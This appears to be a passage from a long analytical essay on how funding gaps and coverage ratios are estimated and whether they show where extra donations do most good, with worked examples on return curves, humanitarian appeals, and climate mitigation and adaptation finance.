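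The smaller requests make it hard to compare one year with the next. In December 2025, the aid charity Concern Worldwide US put coverage of that year's appeal at 27.8 percent. A year later, coverage of the 2026 appeal was 46 percent. But if the UN had still asked for $44 billion, the money it received in 2026 would have covered only about 36 percent, so a good part of the improvement came from asking for less. Concern complained that the UN was listing fewer people as in need than a few years earlier, although needs had become much worse.

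The UN refugee agency has also cut its request, from $8.5 billion for 2026 to $7.1 billion for 2027, while displacement remains near record levels. Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026) reported that the agency had raised $2.9 billion for 2026 by the time it announced the cut. If it raises the same amount in 2027, the funded share of its request will rise from 34 to 41 percent.

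This doesn't mean the shortages are exaggerated. Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026) puts final funding for 2025 at $16.6 billion, or 35 percent of requirements, which left the largest gap on record. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that aid reached 95 million people in 2026, but another 31 million with severe needs got none. OCHA blamed lack of access as well as lack of money, so even full funding might not have brought aid to all of them.

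Publishing coverage ratios hasn't led donors to even them out. In 2017, Iraq's appeal received 95 percent of the money requested and Djibouti's received 27 percent, according to the United Nations' *Humanitarian needs* (2018). Funding per person ranged from $8 in Senegal to $221 in Myanmar. Some of that variation may be reasonable, since a person who has lost their home in a war needs more help than someone who has lost part of a harvest. But ALNAP, a network that studies humanitarian work, reports in *The funding story of 2025* (2025) that high-profile crises, above all Ukraine, have attracted a disproportionate share of the money.

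Donors seem to respond to need to some extent. Sophia Swithern (2018), in *Underfunded Appeals*, studied appeals for Chad, Haiti and Somalia and found that the worst-affected places were generally better funded, though often still short of money. Over half of the agencies in those three appeals seemed to receive nothing.

Swithern also found that nobody was systematically monitoring what happened to people when an appeal was underfunded. Aid workers could describe smaller food rations and the malnutrition that followed, but they recorded such effects only sporadically. Development Initiatives' *UN appeals*, an article about the same study, says that neither donors nor agencies could explain what a 40 percent funding gap meant for the people who needed help, and that donors distrusted the numbers behind the appeals.

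Swithern recommended that agencies make their needs assessments more reliable and that donors rely on the appeals much more when deciding where to give. Donors have little reason to rely on the appeals more until agencies have improved the assessments. A coverage ratio of 27 percent could alert a donor to a crisis in Djibouti they would otherwise have overlooked. To decide whether to move $1 million there from Iraq, they would also need to know what the money would buy in each country, and the appeals system wasn't collecting that information.

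## Whether distance from need shows where the next dollar does most

In the comments on his 2019 critique, *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, Robertson imagined two problems that would cost $100 and $200 to solve completely, each with $50 of funding today. He argued that they "are not equally neglected", because the $200 problem "is much further from being solved".

The funding need here is the cost of solving a problem completely. Suppose one problem needs $100 and another needs $200, and each receives $50. They are equally neglected in absolute terms, but the $200 problem is more neglected by coverage ratio, at 25 percent against 50 percent. Its funding gap is also three times as large, at $150 against $50. But a donor wants to know where the next dollar does more good, which depends on how progress responds to money.

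Dalton (2017), in *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, distinguishes funding gaps from returns functions, which give the good done at every level of spending. The slope of a returns function at the current level of spending is the value of the next dollar, and the size of a funding gap doesn't determine that slope.

### The two problems under different return curves

If solving either problem completely would do one unit of good, the value of the next dollar is the share of the problem it solves.

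In the simplest case, every dollar achieves as much as the last. An EA Forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of paying people to haul it away is roughly proportional to the amount they remove. If one pile costs $100 to clear and another costs $200, a dollar clears 1 percent of the cheaper pile and half a percent of the other. The next dollar is therefore worth twice as much at the $100 problem, which has the higher coverage ratio.

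Suppose instead that returns are logarithmic and each doubling of spending solves another 10 percent of a problem. The $100 problem is then one doubling from completion and 90 percent solved, while the $200 problem is two doublings away and 80 percent solved. The next dollar solves 0.29 percent of either problem, because its effect depends only on present spending and the gain per doubling, which are the same for both, and not on the total need.

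That version assumes that a doubling of spending solves the same share of a cheap problem as of an expensive one. If both curves instead start from zero and reach completion at $100 and $200, the cheaper problem gets slightly more from each doubling, so need matters again, but only a little. One such curve gives 0.0042 for the cheaper problem and 0.0037 for the more expensive one.

Another common curve rises steeply at first and flattens as a problem nears completion. One way to write it is

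share solved = 1 − exp(−kS/N)

where S is spending, N is the need and k sets how quickly returns diminish. If spending equals the need, the problem is 95 percent solved when k is 3 and over 99 percent solved when k is 5. The value of the next dollar is

(k/N) × exp(−kS/N)

A larger need lowers the value of the next dollar because each dollar covers a smaller share of the problem, but it also raises that value because the same $50 has used up fewer of the good opportunities. When k is 3, the two effects nearly cancel, and the next dollar is worth 0.0067 on the $100 problem and 0.0071 on the $200 problem. When k is 5, the $100 problem is already 92 percent solved and has few good opportunities left, while the $200 problem is 71 percent solved. The next dollar is then worth 0.0041 on the $100 problem and 0.0072 on the $200 problem.

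Finally, a problem may yield no benefit until it is fully funded. A single dollar then achieves nothing at either problem. A donor with $50 could fully fund the $100 problem, for a benefit of 0.020 per dollar. Fully funding the other would take $150 and yield only 0.0067 per dollar.

| How progress responds to money | Next dollar at the $100 problem | Next dollar at the $200 problem |
|---|---|---|
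| Proportional | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Logarithmic, 10% per doubling | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| Exponential, k = 3 | 0.0067 | 0.0071 |
| Exponential, k = 5 | 0.0041 | 0.0072 |
| Nothing until completion | 0.020 (average over the last $50) | 0.0067 (average over the last $150) |

Because the spending, needs, gaps and coverage ratios are the same in every row, no rule that uses only those numbers can pick the better problem every time.

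The curve with k = 5 is the most favourable to Robertson, because on it a low coverage ratio goes with better remaining opportunities. Even on that curve, being further from the need raises the value of the next dollar only up to a point. With spending still at $50, the next dollar is worth most at a problem that needs $250, where it brings 0.0074. It brings 0.0039 at a problem that needs $1,000, which is less than at the $100 problem, and 0.0005 at one that needs $10,000. A donor would therefore do about eight times as much good at the $100 problem, which is half funded, as at the $10,000 problem, which has half a percent of the money it needs.

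### When the costlier problem is worth more

Problems often cost more to solve because they affect more people, so it may be unfair to assume that both solutions are worth the same. If solving the $200 problem does twice as much good, every figure in the right-hand column of the table doubles. Under proportional progress, the next dollar then does the same good on either problem, 0.010. Under logarithmic returns, it does twice as much good on the $200 problem as on the $100 problem. It also does more on the $200 problem under both exponential curves, with 0.014 against 0.0067 or 0.0041. If nothing counts until completion, the next dollar still does more on the $100 problem, with 0.020 against 0.013.

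The coverage ratio works best in this setting. Suppose two districts run the same vaccination programme. One has twice as many children, but in both the same proportions live near the clinic, in distant villages and in the mountains. If each has spent the same amount, nurses in the smaller district may already be climbing to mountain settlements while those in the larger one still have villages to visit. The next dollar does more in the larger district, which has the lower coverage ratio.

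If the good done by a full solution is proportional to N, and the share solved depends only on the coverage ratio S/N, then N cancels out of the value of the next dollar, leaving only that ratio. As long as returns diminish, the next dollar does more good where the ratio is lower.

Distance from need shows where the next dollar does most only if the problems are scaled copies of each other, with the same mix of easy and hard opportunities and the same benefit per dollar of need. Two bednet programmes in neighbouring countries might come close, but climate change and AI safety don't, because the money pays for very different kinds of work. Even between scaled copies, the ratios of spending to need only show where the next dollar does more good. To know how much more, a donor would need the curve relating benefit to spending.

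### The objection that the formula stops working

Robertson offered his $100 and $200 example in reply to a commenter who had objected that "more expensive things are worse". The commenter pointed out that giving costlier problems higher neglectedness scores takes the cost out of a formula that should estimate cost-effectiveness. Robertson answered that he might be proposing a slightly different framework, but that he still cared about the good done per unit of effort and didn't believe climate work had reached saturation. The commenter replied that people can use the word "neglected" Robertson's way, but that unless they also redefine scale or solvability, the formula's terms will no longer cancel to give the good done per extra person or dollar.

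The commenter is right about the algebra. In the three-factor formula, neglectedness is 1/S, where S is present spending. Robertson gave no exact replacement, but the simplest version of his idea is N/S, where N is the funding a problem needs. This change multiplies each problem's score by N.

A score built on N/S can't be an amount of good per dollar, because N/S doesn't depend on the currency unit. Measuring spending in cents instead of dollars should reduce the good done per unit of money to a hundredth of what it was. The 1/S term falls by that much, since $50 becomes 5,000 cents. But N/S is 2 for one of Robertson's problems and 4 for the other, whether people count in dollars, cents or yen.

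The new formula gives both trash piles a score of 1 (0.010 × 100 for the cheaper one and 0.005 × 200 for the other), although a dollar clears twice as large a share of the cheaper pile. With logarithmic returns, the scores are 0.29 and 0.58, although the next dollar does equal good at both. If the hauliers double their charges, a dollar clears half as much trash, but the pile's score stays the same because its need has doubled too.

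It is possible to build a formula around need that does give good done per dollar. Scale stays as it is, and the other two factors change together:

- **Scale** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Progress** = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage of the need covered
- **Coverage** = percentage of the need covered ÷ extra dollar

The percentages cancel as they should. But the coverage factor is 1/N, so a larger need now counts against a problem, because each dollar covers less of it. A low coverage ratio can count in a problem's favor only through the progress factor, and only if there is reason to think that the next part of the need contains better opportunities than later parts.

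### Where need already enters the formula

Anyone who uses the original formula has already taken need into account when estimating solvability. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* expresses solvability exactly as the value of the next dollar times present spending, divided by the value of solving the whole problem. That is 0.5 for the cheaper trash pile (0.010 × 50 ÷ 1) and 0.25 for the other.

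When progress is proportional to spending, doubling the $50 clears another half of one pile and another quarter of the other. These fractions are the two coverage ratios, so solvability equals the coverage ratio, and a low ratio lowers the solvability score. If someone also raises the neglectedness score because the ratio is low, the two effects cancel, because the solvability term S/N and the new neglectedness term N/S multiply to 1. Only scale is left, so people would choose the biggest problem, whatever it cost to solve.

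Robertson's own estimate of solvability used a coverage ratio in this way. He started from Project Drawdown's 80 solutions, which would cost $29.6 trillion and avoid 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050. At the 2018 rate of 37 billion tonnes a year, the world would emit 1,110 billion tonnes over that period, so the solutions would avoid nearly all of it. Climate investment was running at $463 billion a year, or $13.9 trillion over thirty years.

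Doubling that investment would add $13.9 trillion, or 47 percent of the cost of the list. Robertson concluded that doubling it would solve between 10 and 100 percent of the problem. He took the cautious end, 10 percent, and raised the solvability score from 4 to the corresponding 6.

If the only difference had been that the solutions cost ten times as much, each dollar would have bought a tenth as much, and the same doubling would have paid for less than 5 percent of them. By Robertson's method, the solvability score should then have been two points lower. Yet his argument about neglectedness would have supported a higher neglectedness score, because climate change would have been even further from the funding it required.

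Robertson said his calculation had many flaws. Dividing a budget by the total price of a list, for example, gives the average progress per dollar, but some items on the list are much cheaper per tonne than others. It's also unclear how much of the existing investment would already go to items on the list.

Several commenters told Robertson to look directly at what a dollar spent on climate change achieves. He responded with *Review of Climate Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, which examines four earlier attempts to estimate the impact of climate change or the cost-effectiveness of work on it. Such estimates don't have to include a spending total or a funding need, but they have very little quantitative research to draw on for warming of 4°C or more. He thought many assumptions in the existing research would understate the damage.

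### When total spending is a poor guide

Absolute neglectedness also has problems, because low spending is no reason to add more if every dollar achieves as much as the last. The 1/S term directly measures marginal value only if total progress rises with the logarithm of spending. *Concave and convex altruism*, another EA Forum post, derives the three-factor formula from that assumption in two lines, but warns that the maths is "neat in large part because we decided to make it neat" and that its elegance can make the result look true by definition.

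Returns can also rise as a cause receives more money. The post gives the example of a gold deposit some way underground. Early digging goes through rock and produces no gold, then the miners reach the easy part of the deposit, and after that each ounce gets harder to extract. A donor choosing between an untouched deposit and a half-dug one would do better to fund the half-dug one, even though it has already received more money. *A cause can be too neglected* quotes Caspar Oesterheld's view that many charitable interventions also face increasing returns at first, as people learn, specialise and gain economies of scale.

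Sometimes a field is so neglected that there is no organisation to donate to. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* had considered giving to adaptation to extreme heat, but rejected it after finding no organisation that worked on it. A donor with $1,000 could not have paid someone to start one, though a wealthy foundation perhaps could have.

Covid vaccines are another example from the same discussion. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. But raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have appreciably changed the chance of solving it, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable difference. A post from the Global Priorities Project makes the general point that if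 a task combines research of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that costs 1,000 units, nobody should expect to finish it for less than 1,000.

An estimate of need is useful in cases like this because it shows a small donor that early money won't solve the problem unless more follows. The commenter noted that early work often attracts later spending, which can make the early work worthwhile. With Covid, though, much more than $2 million was obviously coming regardless of what the first donors did.

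One EA Forum contributor argues that if other donors are well informed and want the same things, they will already have moved their money to wherever it does most good. Suppose two programmes have logarithmic returns, one is twice as promising as the other, and informed donors divide $300 million between them. They will give $200 million to the better programme and $100 million to the other, at which point the next dollar does equal good in both. A newcomer who looked only at the budgets would wrongly think the next dollar would do more good in the smaller programme.

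The contributor suggests looking for problems that receive little money for reasons unrelated to how much good the money would do, such as other people not caring much about those who would benefit. 80,000 Hours makes this argument about future generations, whose interests it thinks society dramatically undervalues. It cites the rule of thumb that someone who cares about a thing X times more than the average person can expect X times the impact, by their own values, from working on it. This is a better argument for AI safety than its small budget alone, but it won't persuade people who don't share the concern for future generations.

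A single total can also hide a shortage of one particular input. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* gives an invented example in which malaria nets have 100 units of capital and 10 of labour, while work on carbon emissions has 30 of each. Output in both fields is 100 times the square root of capital times labour. Although the malaria field has almost twice as many resources in total, an extra worker adds more output there, about 158 units compared with 50 in carbon emissions. A donor would add more by funding work on carbon emissions, where an extra unit of capital adds 50 units of output, compared with about 16 in malaria nets.

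### Evidence on the shape of returns

In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2020) argues that return curves differ in both scale and shape, which makes it difficult to infer the value of the next dollar from the resources already invested. Estimating that value therefore depends partly on what is known about the curves.

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, drawing much of its argument from Cotton-Barratt. He considers a research field with many separate problems, whose difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and assumes that harder problems are as valuable as easy ones. Such a field might have 20 problems that cost around $1 million each to solve and another 20 that cost around $10 million each. The second group brings the same total benefit as the first for ten times the money, which makes returns roughly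 logarithmic.

He also tested this in a spreadsheet. In one model, a field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and researchers worked on all the unsolved ones at once. Under logarithmic returns, the value of further effort would have halved between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work. In the model it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because researchers had solved 81 of the problems and could concentrate on the rest. When he doubled the number of problems, the factor was 1.9. In this model, the next unit of work in a nearly finished field is worth more than logarithmic returns would predict, the reverse of what Robertson's argument would suggest. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the effect was an artefact of the model, since real fields tend to open up new questions as they grow.

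*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws empirical evidence from drug approvals, historical research progress and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more. The data support the pattern within a field, but they can't show that a dollar in a field with $10 million does more than a dollar in another field with $10 billion, because doubling the funding may be worth far more in one than in the other.

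Returns may also diminish more slowly than this. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy tended to assume logarithmic returns by default but used a flatter curve for GiveWell in 2021. On that curve, the value of the next dollar is proportional to spending raised to the power of −0.375. A thousandfold increase in spending makes the next dollar about 13 times less valuable, compared with 1,000 times under logarithmic returns. A curve of this shape also gives a higher value for the cheaper of Robertson's two problems (0.0081, against 0.0053 for the other).

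The post shows that the shape of the curve depends on the mix of opportunities. Halving the required cost-effectiveness makes room for about six times as much total spending with the GiveWell curve, but only twice as much with logarithmic returns. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt said that the flatter kind of curve seemed suitable where there are very many slightly effective ways to spend money, but that he was still drawn to the logarithmic model for finding important research breakthroughs.

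Some small fields may not have reached diminishing returns at all. The reference page *Diminishing returns* reports Michael Dickens's argument that diminishing returns aren't detectable in animal advocacy or in existential risk work, which includes much of AI safety. If Dickens is right, the small budget isn't what makes AI safety a good buy, and its supporters have to show directly what a dollar achieves.

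In computer security, returns seem to fall steeply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on protection. The last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. If a company's expected loss is $1 million, it should spend at most about $370,000, even if closing every weakness would cost $5 million. A $300,000 budget would cover only 6 percent of the cost of closing every weakness, but at least 81 percent of what the company should spend.

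For AI safety, the evidence is mostly theoretical. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, what the lab learns about safety reduces every later danger, so early safety research protects against more of the risk than the same research done late. A low budget today could therefore matter more than an equally low budget in a few years, and neither a spending total nor a coverage ratio would show this. Gan also assumes that learning about safety depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the amount. Under that assumption, a lab that kept its safety computing fixed while its total doubled every six months would learn more and more slowly. Gan based the numerical scenario on judgements about risk rather than measured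 returns, so a donor can't use it to estimate what another dollar would achieve.

### When each measure is informative

Absolute neglectedness is most useful for research of unknown difficulty, such as the earlier example of nuclear fusion. An estimate of the total need adds little there, because any single figure would mostly be a guess.

The coverage ratio is better for comparing programmes that do the same work at different sizes. An aid agency that runs similar feeding programmes in two refugee camps can learn a lot from knowing that one has 80 percent of its budget and the other 30 percent. This works only if the agency calculates both budgets in the same way and the food does about as much good in one camp as in the other.

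The size of a funding gap in dollars matters most to large donors. A foundation with $50 million to give should know whether a snakebite programme can use only another $5 million, because the other $45 million would have to go elsewhere. Someone giving $1,000 rarely has to worry about this, except when an all-or-nothing project is almost fully funded.

Donors don't need any of the three measures when they know the price and effect of what their money buys. A donor who wants to cut emissions can compare what two projects cost per tonne avoided, after checking that the cuts wouldn't have happened anyway. If one project costs $20 a tonne and the other $200, the donor doesn't need to know how many trillions of dollars the world spends on climate change or how many more are required.

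## How climate funding needs are estimated

Estimates that addressing climate change will take several trillion dollars a year usually refer to the cost of meeting a target, typically limiting warming to 1.5°C. One of the main sources of these figures is Climate Policy Initiative (CPI), a research and advisory organisation. CPI tracks what the world spends on climate change each year and compiles estimates of what the world would need to spend, so it publishes both numbers needed to calculate a coverage ratio (spending divided by need).

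CPI collects estimates made by others, puts them on a common basis and reports the range, rather than running its own climate model. This makes the result less dependent on any one forecaster, but the result isn't the cost of an actual plan.

### The Climate Policy Initiative method

*Assessing Top-Down Climate Finance Needs* (Climate Policy Initiative [CPI], 2025) describes two kinds of need. Top-down needs come from models of what each sector would have to build or change to keep warming within 1.5°C at the end of the century. Bottom-up needs are governments' own estimates of what their climate plans would cost. CPI's figures in the trillions are top-down needs, which its staff calculate in four steps.

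The staff found nearly 100 reports on future investment needs or climate damages, and another 20 covering single regions or countries. They favoured recent figures over old ones, original sources over second-hand ones and detailed breakdowns over broad totals. This cut more than 2,000 figures to about 500, from bodies such as the International Energy Agency, the UN's climate science panel and the consulting firm McKinsey.

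Different reports put the same equipment in different categories. For example, the International Energy Agency counts electric car chargers as energy infrastructure, while CPI counts them under private road transport, where it also records spending on them. CPI leaves out investment that it doesn't count as climate finance, including nuclear power. It therefore estimates a smaller climate need for a scenario that relies on nuclear plants instead of wind farms, even if the two cost the same.

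CPI converts the estimates in each report to yearly amounts in 2022 dollars. Some reports give an annual average, others a level to reach by a certain date, and others a total for the whole period, which CPI divides by the number of years. If a report stops at 2030, CPI repeats its average annual figure up to 2050. The repeated figure is probably too low because many scenarios have investment rising over time.

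CPI takes the low, average and high of its sources' estimates for each "solution", meaning a type of measure such as renewable power or forest restoration. In its example for renewables, the estimated need is $150 billion a year in source A, $350 billion in source B and $300–450 billion in source C. The low is therefore $150 billion and the high is $450 billion. For the average, CPI uses the midpoint of source C's range, $375 billion, and takes the mean of the three figures, which is $291.7 billion.

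CPI weights each source equally in that average because it doesn't try to judge whose assumptions are best. That is reasonable for a neutral compiler, but it makes the average sensitive to which reports happen to exist. Without source A, the average in the example would be $362.5 billion, or 24 percent higher. CPI's real figures come from similarly few sources, with four for renewables, three for industry as a whole and only one for hydrogen fuel cells.

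### Scenarios that don't fit together

CPI adds up the low estimates for each sector to get its low total, and calculates its average and high totals the same way. But the underlying scenarios can be incompatible. For example, one may use only renewables for power, while another keeps some fossil fuel plants and relies on carbon removal. The average of their costs isn't the cost of any particular plan.

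Spending in one sector also depends on spending in others within a scenario. It may be low in one sector because more is spent on cutting emissions in another. Suppose one plan puts $3 trillion a year into power and $1 trillion into farming, and another puts $1 trillion into power and $3 trillion into farming. Both plans cost $4 trillion a year, but adding the lowest figure for each sector gives $2 trillion, and adding the highest gives $6 trillion. Adding the sector averages still gives the correct total in this example.

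Climate Policy Initiative says that its low, average and high totals don't correspond to single scenarios, and recommends using them as a general guide to the scale of investment. Treating the low total as a safe minimum is risky because it may be less than any complete plan would cost.

Several other limits that CPI lists also make the need look too small. It found no recent or detailed estimates for rail, public transport, aviation or shipping, so its transport figure is mostly for electric cars and their chargers. It found no recent study for waste and wastewater. Most models include the price of equipment but not costs such as retraining workers, planning, and running the policies that would get the equipment built. CPI also leaves out investment that older scenarios called for before 2024, most of which probably never happened.

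CPI's estimate of the need may be too large for at least one reason. CPI raises older estimates to account for general inflation but doesn't adjust them for the falling price of clean technology. Electricity from solar panels became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2024, and an estimate made even a few years ago may assume higher prices for panels and batteries than today's. The error is probably modest, since most of the reports CPI uses for energy date from 2022 or later.

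### Coverage ratios for cutting emissions

*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which CPI published in June 2026 with its latest totals, puts climate finance at $2.0 trillion in 2024, the first year it passed that mark. About $1.9 trillion of this went to mitigation (cutting emissions), $64 billion to adaptation, and $36 billion to projects that did both.

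They estimate that mitigation needs an average of $7.8 trillion a year from 2025 to 2030 and $9 trillion a year from 2031 to 2035. The lower bound for 2031–35 is $6.2 trillion. Comparing these needs with mitigation spending in 2024 gives the following:

| Mitigation need | Annual need | Funding gap | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, 2025–30 | $7.8 trillion | $5.9 trillion | 24% |
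| Average estimate, 2031–35 | $9.0 trillion | $7.1 trillion | 21% |
| Lower bound, 2031–35 | $6.2 trillion | $4.3 trillion | 31% |

The world was therefore spending between a fifth and a third of what CPI estimates it needs. Counting only the five sectors that the needs estimates cover, which received about $1.8 trillion, lowers the ratios by one or two percentage points. The last two rows compare spending in 2024 with needs several years later, so those ratios will rise if spending keeps growing.

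Future growth in climate finance is uncertain. Climate finance rose by 22 percent in 2022, 16 percent in 2023 and 6 percent in 2024, and a preliminary estimate puts growth in 2025 at only 2.5 percent. If mitigation spending returned to its average growth since 2019, about 15 percent a year, it would reach the $6.2 trillion lower bound in 2033. If it kept growing at its 2024 rate of 7 percent, it would get there ten years later.

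Slower growth in spending doesn't always mean slower progress. If the price of solar panels halves and a country installs as many as the year before, its spending on them also halves. The country is cutting emissions just as fast, but the coverage ratio falls and stays lower until somebody updates the estimate of need. Abraham and colleagues accept that cheaper technology may explain part of the slowdown, but think investment still has to rise much faster.

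The coverage ratio can also change when CPI revises its records of past finance. In its 2025 methods document, CPI put climate finance in 2022 at $1.46 trillion and the annual need up to 2030 at $7.5 trillion, a ratio of 19 percent. It now puts 2022 finance at $1.63 trillion, which raises the ratio to 22 percent if the estimated need stays the same.

The overall ratio also hides large differences between sectors. Nearly 95 percent of mitigation finance goes to energy, transport and buildings, where the technology is mature and investors can see how they will profit. In 2024, industry received $29 billion in climate finance, and farming, forests and fisheries together received $21 billion. CPI recommends that governments and development banks stop competing with private investors in the mature sectors and support the sectors those investors avoid.

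This is more useful to a donor than the 24 percent figure because it identifies places that might not get money without help. It doesn't prove that the next dollar would do more good there. Abraham and colleagues say that industry, farming and waste attract little investment partly because the projects are riskier and their business models less certain, and some of those projects may be worse.

### Adaptation needs in developing countries

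The best-known estimates for adaptation come from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which publishes an annual report on the subject. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) gives the main figures from the November 2026 edition, the same figures Greenpeace used. The estimated need is $305 billion a year, and international public finance provides $28.2–31.7 billion, or 9 to 10 percent of that.

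EconoTimes' *UNEP Says Tripled Adaptation Finance Could Cover 20%-29% of Developing Countries’ Needs* (2026) points out that this comparison is between money given in 2024 and a need in 2035. Prices will also have risen by 2035. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) reports a need of $420 billion a year by 2035, which is about what $305 billion becomes after eleven years of 3 percent inflation.

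At the 2025 climate talks in Brazil, governments agreed to aim to triple adaptation finance by 2035, which would bring it to $85–120 billion a year. UNEP reports that this would cover 20 to 29 percent of the need, based on the $420 billion estimate, which accounts for inflation. Using the $305 billion estimate, which does not, would overstate the share at 28 to 39 percent. Coverage also varies by country, and UNEP expects the same tripling to meet 49 to 84 percent of the need in the least developed countries and small island states.

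UNEP estimates the need in two ways, by modelling what each sector would have to spend and by starting from the plans that governments have published. EcoPortal's *El PNUMA advierte que la inversión privada en adaptación climática solo cubre* (2026) reports that 115 of 155 developing countries had costed their plans by July 2026, for a total of $200–210 billion a year. UNEP derives a central estimate of $286 billion from these plans. Its models give $320 billion, and the published figure of $305 billion lies between the two.

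A year earlier, UNEP had published a modelled need of over $310 billion, and the estimate based on national plans was $365 billion.

| UNEP report | Modelled need | Need based on national plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (2023 prices) | $310 billion | $365 billion |
| 2026 (2024 prices) | $320 billion | $286 billion |

The headline figure barely changed, from $310 billion to $305 billion, but the estimate from national plans fell by more than a fifth. The modelled need rose by about 3 percent, which a year's inflation could explain. One possible reason for the drop in the plan-based estimate is that UNEP had costed plans from 18 more countries than the 97 it had in 2025, so it had to guess less about the rest.

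The downward revision of estimated need makes adaptation look better funded. Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation* puts international public finance for adaptation at $26 billion in 2023, which was 7 percent of the $365 billion need that UNEP then estimated from national plans. The 2024 figure is 10 to 11 percent of the new estimate, but would have been only 8 to 9 percent of the old one.

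UNEP's $305 billion also leaves out the needs of private companies and households, such as protecting factories from storms or cooling offices. EcoPortal reports an estimate of about $260 billion a year for these. Adding them would nearly double the total need, and international public finance would then cover only 5 or 6 percent of it. But companies don't usually expect foreign governments to pay for storm-proofing their factories, so the larger total includes costs that aid was never meant to cover.

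CPI's figure of $64 billion for adaptation is about twice UNEP's because it includes private money and domestic spending. CPI's figure covers the whole world, while UNEP's $305 billion estimate of need covers only developing countries, so dividing the first by the second would give a misleadingly high ratio of 21 percent.

*Climate adaptation could need $1.2 trillion a year by 2050* (Krishnan, Chockalingam and Johansson, 2026) reports a global estimate from the McKinsey Global Institute. According to the article, adaptation returns three dollars for every dollar spent. If so, much more spending is warranted, but the last few projects could lose money even with an average return of three to one.

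### Needs stated in national plans

Governments also estimate the cost of cutting emissions in their national plans. Their totals are well below CPI's top-down figures, mainly because the plans aren't ambitious enough to hold warming to 1.5°C. The totals are also incomplete, because most of the countries that give costs are developing ones. A coverage ratio based on national plans would therefore be higher than CPI's, but it would measure progress towards a weaker goal.

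National plans have some advantages over global models. The people who write them know which bridges flood and which power lines are failing, and many of the plans list specific projects a donor could fund. They usually separate what a country will finance itself from what it will do only with foreign help. These details are closer to what a donor needs than an estimate of total world spending on renewable energy.

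A national climate plan that asks for foreign help is partly a bid for money, so the government has a reason to ask for a lot. It may also promise little, and so ask for less, to avoid being accused of breaking its promises. Estimates from models are not directly subject to these incentives, though the people who choose the assumptions might be.

Both approaches estimate the cost of a goal that somebody has already chosen. Researchers at Oxford University's Smith School instead estimated what climate finance goal would be economically justifiable, which is closer to warranted spending. Their estimates ranged from $0.3 trillion to $9.5 trillion. A $1 trillion contribution would be more than three times the low end and about a tenth of the high end, so the range is too wide to show whether climate finance is too low or too high.

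### Gross investment and incremental cost

Suppose a family replaces its old car with an electric one for $35,000. A similar petrol car would have cost $30,000. The gross investment is $35,000, the full price of the electric car. The incremental cost is $5,000, because the family would have spent the other $30,000 anyway. If the electric car saves $8,000 in fuel and repairs over its life, the family is $3,000 better off than it would have been with the petrol car.

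CPI mostly counts gross investment. Households bought $111 billion of electric cars in 2024, and CPI includes the full amount in its climate finance total. If every purchase had been like this family's, only about $16 billion would have been incremental cost. CPI counts only the extra cost in some cases, such as the cost of carbon capture equipment at fossil fuel power plants.

The estimated needs are also gross figures. Climate Policy Initiative warns against treating them as additional to business-as-usual spending, because part of the money would come from redirecting current high-carbon investment. The gap of $5.9 trillion a year is therefore much larger than the extra money needed. It includes the full price of low-carbon cars, boilers and power stations, even where people would otherwise have bought high-carbon ones.

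Estimates of the extra climate funding needed depend heavily on the baseline used. McKinsey's 2022 report *The Net-Zero Transition* estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would take $9.2 trillion a year of spending on energy and land use, $3.5 trillion more than the $5.7 trillion the world was spending at the time. Critics answered that spending would rise over the following decades anyway, as populations and incomes grew. They put the increase above business as usual at less than $1 trillion a year.

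| Present or expected spending | Compared with | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CPI: $1.9 trillion on mitigation in 2024 | $7.8 trillion | 24% |
| McKinsey: $5.7 trillion on all energy and land use | $9.2 trillion | 62% |
| Critics: over $8.2 trillion under business as usual | $9.2 trillion | over 89% |

The percentages in the last two rows are high because McKinsey's total covers all energy and land-use assets, including ones that burn fossil fuels. They don't mean the world is 62 or 89 percent of the way to net zero. Under business as usual, people would spend nearly enough money overall, but much of it on high-emission assets. CPI counts only climate solutions, so its ratio is a better measure of how far the switch to them has gone.

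Dividing gross spending by incremental cost would also be a mistake. With CPI's gross spending of $1.9 trillion and an incremental cost of under $1 trillion, the coverage ratio would be more than 190 percent, which would suggest that climate change has about twice the money it needs. A proper incremental ratio would require an estimate of how much current spending is incremental.

#### The Economist's argument

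In November 2024, The Economist argued in *The energy transition will be much cheaper than you think* that the usual figures overstate the cost. It said the underlying scenarios involve extremely fast, and therefore expensive, emissions cuts, assume implausibly rapid growth in the economy and energy demand, and underestimate how fast clean technology gets cheaper. It added that the figures report total investment, although the world will have to spend heavily on energy anyway. It concluded that the incremental cost is probably under $1 trillion a year, or less than 1 percent of the world economy.

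The last two points are strong. The price of solar power has fallen very quickly, and CPI itself says that the needs it estimates aren't additional to business as usual. The first point is an objection to the 1.5°C goal, since a looser limit allows slower emissions cuts. It gives a reason to estimate the cost of a different target, but doesn't show that the estimates for 1.5°C are wrong.

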